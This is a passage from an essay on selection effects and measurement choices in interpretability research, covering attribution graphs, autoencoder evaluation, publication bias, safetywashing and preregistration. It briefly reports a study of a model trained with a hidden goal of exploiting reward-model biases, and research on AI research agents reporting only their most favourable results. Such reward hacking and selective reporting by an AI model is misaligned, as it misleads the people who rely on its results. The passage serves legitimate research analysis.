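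For each prompt, the researchers then add the transcoder's errors back into the replacement model as fixed error terms. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each attention head reads from, and freeze the factors that rescale activations. This makes the input to each latent a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error terms, and these contributions are the edges of the graph. The researchers then prune the graph, typically keeping the tenth of the nodes with the most influence on the output. Finally, they label the latents, group similar ones by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

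The patched model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms correct for any difference, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good.

### Half the tokens, a quarter of the prompts

Without the patches, the best replacement for the research model matched the original's next token on 50 percent of test prompts. According to a footnote, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence.

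These two conditions probably affect the score in opposite directions. Leaving out confident predictions should lower the match rate because they are hard to overturn, while leaving out wrong predictions should raise it because they are probably closer calls on average. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the confident ones to avoid "boring" tokens. The 50 percent is therefore a fair figure for moderately difficult tokens that the model gets right, and the rate on ordinary text could well be higher. The figure doesn't carry over to Haiku, whose transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

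Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Completeness gives partial credit by measuring the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Ameisen and colleagues show this graph as an illustration, so its scores are not averages.

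Pruning leaves out more. For a prompt about an acronym, they show how completeness falls when pruned nodes count as errors:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The hand-drawn diagrams leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. Leaving them out is a sensible way to make a diagram readable, but none of these scores applies to the diagrams most readers will look at.

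In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the graphs to study Haiku. They estimated that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the success rate on a random sample of Haiku's conversations could be quite different.

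The failures aren't spread evenly over prompts either. Because the graphs copy the attention patterns, they can't explain why a head attended to one position and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In another case, the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A safety auditor might care more about that prompt than about most of the prompts where the method worked.

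### What the successes suggest by themselves

The best-known example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku started the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". This is strong evidence that Haiku planned the rhyme in that poem.

The couplet is weaker evidence about poems in general. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned. Readers who see only the couplet will tend to generalise from it. One commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary post on the Alignment Forum, wrote that Claude decides on the rhyming word and then works out a sentence that leads to it. The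 commenter did not mention the poems in which no latents for planned words were found.

Lindsey and colleagues are mostly careful about this. They call their examples existence proofs and "a biased sample", and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of suppressing the latents, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. Still, their introduction says that Haiku "routinely" reasons through several steps internally, which is a claim about frequency that selected successes can't support.

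They did count in one case, when they studied a model trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score its answers. A latent for those biases was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format but on only 1 of the same 100 without that format. These counts show how general the finding is, at least for prompts of that kind.

Two months after the papers came out, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing graphs of open models, and it still described the graphs as revealing the steps only partially. A later LessWrong post, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, automates the grouping of latents and reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two "classic" circuits for naming capitals. Lindsey and colleagues had already used a question of this type, about the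 capital of the state containing Dallas, as their introductory success. The scores help judge the new grouping method, but they don't update the estimate of a quarter.

### Keeping only correct answers

A more common way to select prompts is to keep only those the model answers correctly. Mueller and colleagues do this in the part of MIB that looks for particular variables inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. In each test, they run the model on a prompt and a counterfactual prompt, copy the supposed variable from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They drop every example where the model is wrong on the original prompt or any of the counterfactuals.

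Leaving out prompts the model gets wrong is right if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds. A model that can't add may not represent the carried 1 at all, so a failed test wouldn't show whether the method works. The editing test RAVEL also mostly uses facts the model gets right, because if a model doesn't know which country a city is in, no swap of latents can make it name that country.

Requiring correct answers on the counterfactuals also filters out lucky guesses. Gemma-2-2B gets 79 percent of the easy four-choice science questions in MIB right. If it answered some questions reliably and picked at random on the rest, it would answer 72 percent reliably and get another 7 percent right by chance. About 9 percent of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, with no mechanism behind them worth explaining. Also requiring a correct answer on one counterfactual version would reduce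 that share to about 2 percent.

However, the filter can leave different models with different sets of problems. Gemma-2-2B answers 65 percent of MIB's additions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answers 96 percent. If each model's errors were independent and equally common on the counterfactuals, requiring correct answers to both the original and the counterfactual would keep about 42 percent of the pairs for Gemma and 92 percent for Llama. Errors probably cluster on harder sums, so Gemma's share would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 65 percent. The problems left for Gemma would probably be easier than those left for Llama.

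An easier set doesn't guarantee a good score. Mueller and colleagues' best method overall, distributed alignment search, learns directions in the activations that match a proposed variable. When that variable was the carried 1, the method's predictions were correct in 35 percent of tests at Gemma's best layer and 65 percent at Llama's.

A bigger limitation of keeping only correct answers is that wrong answers also have causes, and people often use interpretability to find them. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's latents for familiar names suppress its "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, we need to find out why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but a correct-answer filter would remove those prompts. Fidelity can be measured on them too, since a good explanation should reproduce the model's wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest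 extending their benchmark to failures.

### What the dropped prompts do to the average

Suppose a researcher keeps 40 percent of the prompts and the explanation's fidelity on them is 0.90. On the 60 percent that the filter removed, it is 0.30. Over all the prompts, the fidelity is

$$0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54$$

The right number for a claim about how the model responds to addition problems is 0.54. If the filter kept correct answers, 0.90 is right for the narrower claim about how the model adds when it adds correctly.

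Usually nobody has measured the 0.30. A reader who knows the kept share can still work out limits. If fidelity has to lie between 0 and 1, the overall figure here must be between 0.36 and 0.96. That range is wide, which is itself useful to know. With 95 percent of the prompts kept, it would run only from about 0.86 to 0.91. Without the kept share, a reader can't calculate any range. (For circuit scores, which can go above 100 percent on single prompts, these limits don't hold.)

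A filter that keeps only the prompts the model answers correctly depends only on the model, so every explanation of that model is tested on the same prompts. If researchers instead drop the prompts where their own explanation failed, the score is high because of the selection, and a worse explanation could reach the same score by dropping more prompts. Anthropic's case studies were selected in this second way. They can still show that a mechanism exists, but they need to be reported alongside the estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

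### The token where a latent is most active

Selection can also happen within a prompt. To find out whether a latent matters, researchers often switch it off at one token and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. A latent may be active at many tokens, and researchers usually choose the one where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines how this choice affects comparisons between autoencoders. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and both of its language models are from the Gemma family.

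In six autoencoders that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, latents were active at a median of 103 tokens each in the test text, so the convention leaves out nearly all the tokens where the effect could be measured. The token it keeps also depends on the autoencoder, because it is chosen by the autoencoder's own activity levels. Noël matched latents between these autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. Depending on the pair of autoencoders, the chosen token was the same for only 30 to 48 percent of matched latents. Even for latents with nearly identical directions, the figure was at most 60 percent.

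To see how much this matters, Noël trained six autoencoders on each of two models, all from the same random start, so that a given latent began with the same direction in each. One of the six was a reference, and the other five each differed from it in one training choice: a lower learning rate, fewer active latents, a different order of the text, or one of two limits on how far the directions could move. Noël then split the variance in the measured effects into parts. One part comes from particular latents having different effects in different autoencoders, which a reader would normally take as a real difference between the autoencoders.

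| Model | Each autoencoder measured at its own tokens | All measured at shared tokens | Shared tokens, second selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

For Gemma-2-2B, the disagreement became too small to detect once all six autoencoders were measured at the same tokens. For Gemma-3-1B, the size of the drop depends on the rule for choosing the shared tokens. The first rule favours tokens where all six autoencoders are strongly active, which avoids the most disputed tokens. Under the second rule, which doesn't favour such tokens, only about half of the drop remains. Noël wrote down the prediction and the decision rule for this check beforehand and reports both results.

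More text made the problem worse. With sixteen times as much test text, two of Noël's own Gemma-2-2B autoencoders picked the same token for 10.0 percent of latents, down from 18.1 percent, because there were more tokens to choose from.

The experiment also filtered its latents, including one only if all six autoencoders activated it at enough shared tokens. Of 240 latents sampled per model, the first two columns of the table cover 93 for Gemma-2-2B and 53 for Gemma-3-1B, or 39 and 22 percent. In the full samples, with each autoencoder measured at its own tokens, the disagreement was 18.4 and 24.8 percent of the variance, so the filter removed the latents that were most affected. Noël correctly points out that the filter can't have created the drop between the two measurements, because both use the same latents. But we still don't know whether using shared tokens would reduce the disagreement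 for the other latents. In Gemma-2-2B, 109 of the 240 had no shared tokens, so this couldn't be measured for them.

The convention probably also exaggerates effects, since switching off a latent where it is most active changes the residual stream most. In Noël's data, the strength and rank of a latent's activity and the token's place in the text together explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in effect among the tokens tested for each latent. But all of those tokens were among the latent's strongest, so the result provides little evidence about the many tokens where it is weakly active.

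### Special tokens and a few powerful latents

Leaving a token out is sometimes clearly right. In many models, every text starts with a special marker whose activation can be very large. In one of Google's autoencoders, including the marker lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than always predicting the mean. Nothing comes before the marker, so its activation is the same in every text, and an autoencoder that fails there may work well everywhere else. The 0.863 is therefore more useful, as long as the exclusion is reported.

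Noël states that the treatment of special tokens can reverse a comparison between dictionaries. The change in explained variance makes that plausible if one paper includes the marker and another doesn't. However, the reversal the preprint documents with figures comes from a different choice, whether to divide a latent's effect by the size of the change made to the activation. Noël compared the most rarely active latents in a trained dictionary with similarly rare ones in an untrained dictionary. The trained latents' typical effect was 0.68 times that of the untrained latents before dividing and 1.69 times after. Both results were statistically significant, with 40 latents in one group and 35 in the other.

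The choice of latents can matter as much as the choice of tokens, because a few latents have most of the effect. Noël sampled 300 latents from each of nine released autoencoders, and the strongest 5 percent accounted for 36 to 73 percent of the total effect, depending on the autoencoder. A paper that demonstrates a handful of powerful latents may therefore describe them accurately but give a poor idea of the rest. For the same reason, a few latents can substantially change an average over a few hundred. In one comparison of two dictionaries, the variance of the effects was 42.1 times as large in one as in the other. Removing one of the 240 latents reduced this ratio to 7.2 but didn't change the ratio of the medians.

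### An audit of five papers

Noël also checked five papers, published between 2023 and 2026, that switch off one latent at a time and report the size of the effect. They include OpenAI's paper on the GPT-4 autoencoder and Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Noël writes that none of them reports the position of the measurement, but the preprint's table lists "one curated token" for the Claude 3 Sonnet study. None reports dividing the effect by the size of the change, although according to the table, the measure in OpenAI's paper works differently.

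An audit like this can show only what researchers report, and Noël acknowledges that some of them may have controlled for position without writing it down. AI agents helped read the papers, and Noël then checked each paper's method against the original. Five papers are also too few to estimate how common the omission is across the field.

The audit is more convincing because Noël had made the same omission. In an earlier version of the preprint, Noël measured each latent at its own strongest tokens without saying so, and concluded that how much a latent matters isn't a property of the latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after repeating the measurements at shared tokens.

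### Attempted, kept and explained

Readers could see the effect of leaving cases out if a paper reported how many cases the researchers attempted, how many they kept after filtering, and how many the explanation covered, judged by a standard set in advance. The cases are prompts for a circuit and latents for a dictionary. In a test that switches latents off, the tokens at which each latent was active are also cases. A paper should give the reason for each exclusion and report the score for the excluded cases too, where it can be calculated.

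Attribution graphs need a little more work, because someone has to judge whether a graph gives satisfying insight. Researchers could draw a random sample of prompts, write down what would count as an explanation before they look at any graphs, and have a second person judge some of the results. Ameisen and colleagues already had a suitable sample in the 260 passages of ordinary text they used for the automatic scores. Judging all 260 by hand would take a long time, but 50 would be enough to tell a success rate of a quarter from one of a half.

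Recording failures takes little work if researchers do it as they go. Reconstructing them afterwards is much harder, because people rarely save graphs they learned nothing from.

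## Measurement choices and publication incentives are different causes

Besides dropping prompts and latents, researchers can leave whole experiments unpublished. This makes a method look better than it is without changing any published number. A measurement choice, by contrast, changes the number itself, as the zero baseline did for the Gemma-7B autoencoders. Anyone with the published losses can recalculate those autoencoders' scores.

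Publication selection occurs when a result's chance of publication depends on how it came out. The published scores can then be too high as a group even if each one is correct. Rerunning one paper's experiments under stricter settings won't reveal this, because its settings may be fine. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) describes the same effect in science generally, where a preference for publishing significant findings inflates reported effect sizes even when the experiments and statistics have no flaws.

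### Twenty teams with equally good autoencoders

Suppose twenty teams each design a sparse autoencoder, and every design is exactly as good as the existing one. Each team scores its autoencoder once, on a metric with a standard deviation of 0.022 across random seeds. Chanin's figures imply about that much noise for spurious correlation removal with 500 latents switched off. Only the team with the highest score writes a paper.

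The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected lead is

$$1.87 \times 0.022 \approx 0.041$$

The paper therefore reports a gain of about 0.04 when the real gain is zero. Nobody chose a lenient ablation or a favourable layer, and the winning team disclosed everything it did. The reported gain grows with the number of teams and shrinks if each team averages several runs.

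| Teams | Expected lead, one run each | Expected lead, average of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.025 |

Repeating the winner's evaluation with the same seed gives the same score. A new seed gives a score about 0.04 lower on average, but the scores are noisy enough that a drop of this size between two runs is not unusual. To recognise selection, readers would need to see the other nineteen scores, or reruns of many published results with new seeds in which most scores fell.

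If one team had tried all twenty designs and reported only the best, the arithmetic would be the same, but the selection would be a measurement choice that the team could disclose by writing "best of twenty". *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines whether AI systems that do machine-learning research make this kind of selection, running several methods on the test data and reporting only the most favourable result. When twenty separate teams each try one design, the team with the best result has made no such selection to disclose and may not know that the other teams exist.

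### How each cause makes the other worse

Selecting the highest score for publication can spread a setting that raises scores, even if nobody chose it for that reason. Suppose ten of the twenty teams use a convention that adds 0.03 to every score, perhaps because it was the default in their software. The highest score will then come from one of those ten about 95 percent of the time, and later teams will probably copy the published set-up. Researchers who want to publish and know which setting scores higher also have an incentive to choose it, which can spread it further.

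Missing details also hide how much selection there was. If each of the twenty teams tries four random starts and reports only the best, the published score is the best of eighty, and the expected lead rises from 0.041 to 0.053. A reader who assumes one run per team will underestimate the effect of selection. Such omissions are plausible, given what Noël's audit of five papers found missing.

A review from another field found signs of both causes. McGreivy and Hakim, whose results *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises, examined 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93 percent of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim also concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning lost. Anyone could expose a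 weak baseline by rerunning the comparison against a better solver, but that wouldn't recover the unpublished results.

### Exploration without fixed metrics

For interpretability, the evidence is more anecdotal. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor and co-author of AxBench, gave an insider's account in 2026, in annotations to a comic song he had written about the field's disputes. Autoencoders are supposed to discover concepts without supervision, but he wrote that researchers start with an intuition about what should happen, and if it doesn't happen, they adjust the set-up and try again, moving closer to the result they expected. This doesn't require dishonesty. Each adjustment may be an improvement, but researchers who stop adjusting once they like the result will get favourable results too often.

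Potts also thinks that a field without shared benchmarks gives its attention to groups and ideas that are already popular, whatever they produce, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. He thinks most negative evaluations of autoencoders carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise autoencoders too. If so, publishing a negative result isn't enough, because people also have to notice it.

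These are one researcher's impressions. He isn't neutral, since AxBench produced some of the negative evaluations, and he admits to some sour grapes about Anthropic's influence. He doesn't accept that interpretability is doing worse than other areas of AI.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn argue for exploring without fixed metrics. They say a young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to compare, so a single number gives it too little guidance. They compare some interpretability papers to cargo-cult science because the researchers measure a metric very carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. When Olah and Jermyn worked on a new way of training dictionaries, the summary statistics looked promising, but they inspected the latents and found that the statistics were misleading.

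They also describe an incentive to report such numbers. Summary statistics are easier to defend than a strange pattern, because a researcher who presents results in a familiar format is at worst still doing recognisable science.

Instead of using significance tests, Olah and Jermyn look for the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope, which would still have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never reported them.

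A cherry-picked example, such as Anthropic's rhyming couplet, can show that something exists, but not how often it happens or which method is better. The best of twenty scores is about as high as chance would make it, so the nineteen missing scores matter, unlike the dull objects Hooke left out. Olah and Jermyn concede that researchers can easily fool themselves with qualitative work. The pattern must also come from the model and not from its input, which they acknowledge when they discuss image-explanation methods whose output mostly reflects the original picture. Autoencoders trained on untrained language models have the same problem, since a latent for "river" can come from the text alone.

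Potts partly sympathizes with their view but worries about how long the exploratory phase can last. He began in linguistics, where Chomsky's Minimalist Program of 1995 still hasn't become a settled theory. He also argues that benchmarks help outsiders, because people are likely to consider an unfashionable idea if it scores well. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so a company like Anthropic could afford to explore freely and still run fair comparisons.

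### Safetywashing and its successors

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which general capability gains are presented as AI safety gains. The paper combines each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capabilities score, then correlates that score with results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities or training compute. For chat models, the correlation with capabilities was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which the paper classes as an alignment benchmark, but negative for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

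One of their examples shows how much the choice of metric can matter. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, but 0.20 with another, the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term that improves as the model gets more accurate, so a developer could report better "calibration" just by training a more capable model.

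Ren and colleagues suggest three incentives behind safetywashing. People tend to count work by well-known safety researchers as safety work, companies want to appear responsible, and applicants want to appeal to funders who support safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study's correlations don't test them. The study also leaves out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so it doesn't show that interpretability scores track capabilities.

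A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), examined AI agent benchmarks and compared models from the same developer. The correlation between capability and safety was positive in some cases and negative in others, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Capability therefore doesn't explain every safety score.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those labelled with the same capability concept ranked models consistently, but those labelled with the same safety concept didn't. A concept like safety may have several distinct parts, so the researchers don't take this disagreement as proof that the safety benchmarks are bad. But the disagreement makes selective reporting easier, because a developer can publish the benchmark on which its model did well and describe it as a test of the whole concept.

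### DeepMind publishes its negative results

Researchers sometimes publish results that go against their own work. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the harmful-intent results in informal notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". Probes on autoencoder latents had done worse than ordinary linear probes. The team had invested heavily in autoencoders and released the Gemma Scope collection, so it had reason to hope for a better outcome. It speculated that the whole field had over-invested.

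The notes include an adjustment of the kind Potts describes. After disappointing early results, Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders lacked latents specific to chat, so they trained some on the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning on chat closed only about half the gap to the linear probes. They reported both the change and the remaining gap, so readers can see that they adjusted the autoencoders after the first results. Before comparing the methods, they also removed misleading formatting differences that autoencoders had helped them find in the data, and they disclosed that this slightly favoured the linear probes.

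Smith and colleagues also pointed to the shortage of successes elsewhere, arguing that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks where they beat simple methods. Publication selection strengthens this argument, because researchers with a convincing success would have had a strong incentive to publish it.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the notes that even a perfect set of latents might not make a probe that uses only a few of them generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a question that isn't specific to autoencoders. He was still glad the team had run it. The forum's curators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results.

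Another commenter in the thread with Marks described a result that had received much less attention. In 2023, participants in a research mentoring programme had found that difference-of-means directions worked well for both classification and steering, but the results appeared only in a forum post and as one figure in a larger paper. Two years later, AxBench found the same simple method among the best detectors. Failing to highlight a result can therefore delay a field even when the result is public.

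Kantamneni and colleagues provide another counter-example besides the DeepMind notes. They published their largely negative probing study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post.

A company may find it easier to release a negative result about a research method than one about its product. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting of publications, according to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. The autoencoder notes report problems with a technique, tested on the smaller, open Gemma models, so they don't show how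 DeepMind would treat an embarrassing finding about Gemini.

### Disclosure and code

If a paper discloses its settings and releases its code, readers can see a measurement choice and change it. But running the code as released normally reproduces the inflated number, so someone still has to recognise which setting matters and try an alternative. Code for the final experiment also doesn't show how many earlier versions the researchers abandoned or what other teams left unpublished.

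*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) ran the released code of interpretability projects and found that execution failures and weak reproducibility were still common. Its automated checker also raised problems that human experts hadn't, especially with reproducibility and generalisation. Such a checker could reduce the effort of checking, but it can't determine which ablation suits a claim unless somebody has stated the claim precisely.

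Norms about settings can also weaken over time. Ren and colleagues give the example of research on whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. Early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but follow-up papers increasingly used metrics that didn't. Building the control into the metric is therefore safer than asking everyone to remember it.

### Preregistration, registered reports and null results

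Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, the analysis and the rule for judging the outcome before seeing the data, which makes failed predictions harder to leave out. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when researchers merge models, lists fourteen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had split results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) applies preregistration to a geometric question about autoencoder latents in Gemma. It judges each prediction against a fixed threshold, and its title describes the outcome as a "preregistered reversal".

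*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary, rather than pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because researchers can easily try many versions and readers can't see the search. The same reasoning applies to autoencoder metrics, many of which take under an hour to run. Others can also easily repeat such experiments, which weakens the case a little. The paper adds that researchers can still explore as long as they label the work as exploratory, so Olah and Jermyn could still look for unexpected patterns.

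Readers also need to be able to check when the researchers wrote the plan. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) comes with its registration document and version history, so readers can compare the plan with the data that followed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) discloses that it relies on a private repository without an independent timestamp. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports the outcome of every preregistered prediction, but ten of the frozen files remain unavailable. A date recorded by an outside registry would be stronger evidence than any of these.

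Preregistration can't fix a bad measurement choice. A team could preregister zero ablation on the residual stream, follow the plan exactly and report 98 percent. Preregistration also doesn't oblige anyone to publish. If all twenty teams kept their plans private, the team with the best result could still publish the only paper. A public registry would at least show that nineteen other studies had started.

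Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a psychology study by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96 percent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since researchers might use registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The format also relies on reviewers to notice a lenient baseline in the plan, and it suits exploratory work poorly.

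Publishing null results is the most direct remedy for the missing experiments. If all twenty teams published, readers could see that the average gain was close to zero. *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes the shortage of negative results to rejection, the time it takes to write them up and the lack of citations, and recommends funding conference workshops that accept them. A null result can still be wrong, because with noise of 0.022, a team that scored each autoencoder once could easily miss a real gain of 0.05. Null results therefore need to report settings and repeated runs in as much detail as positive ones.
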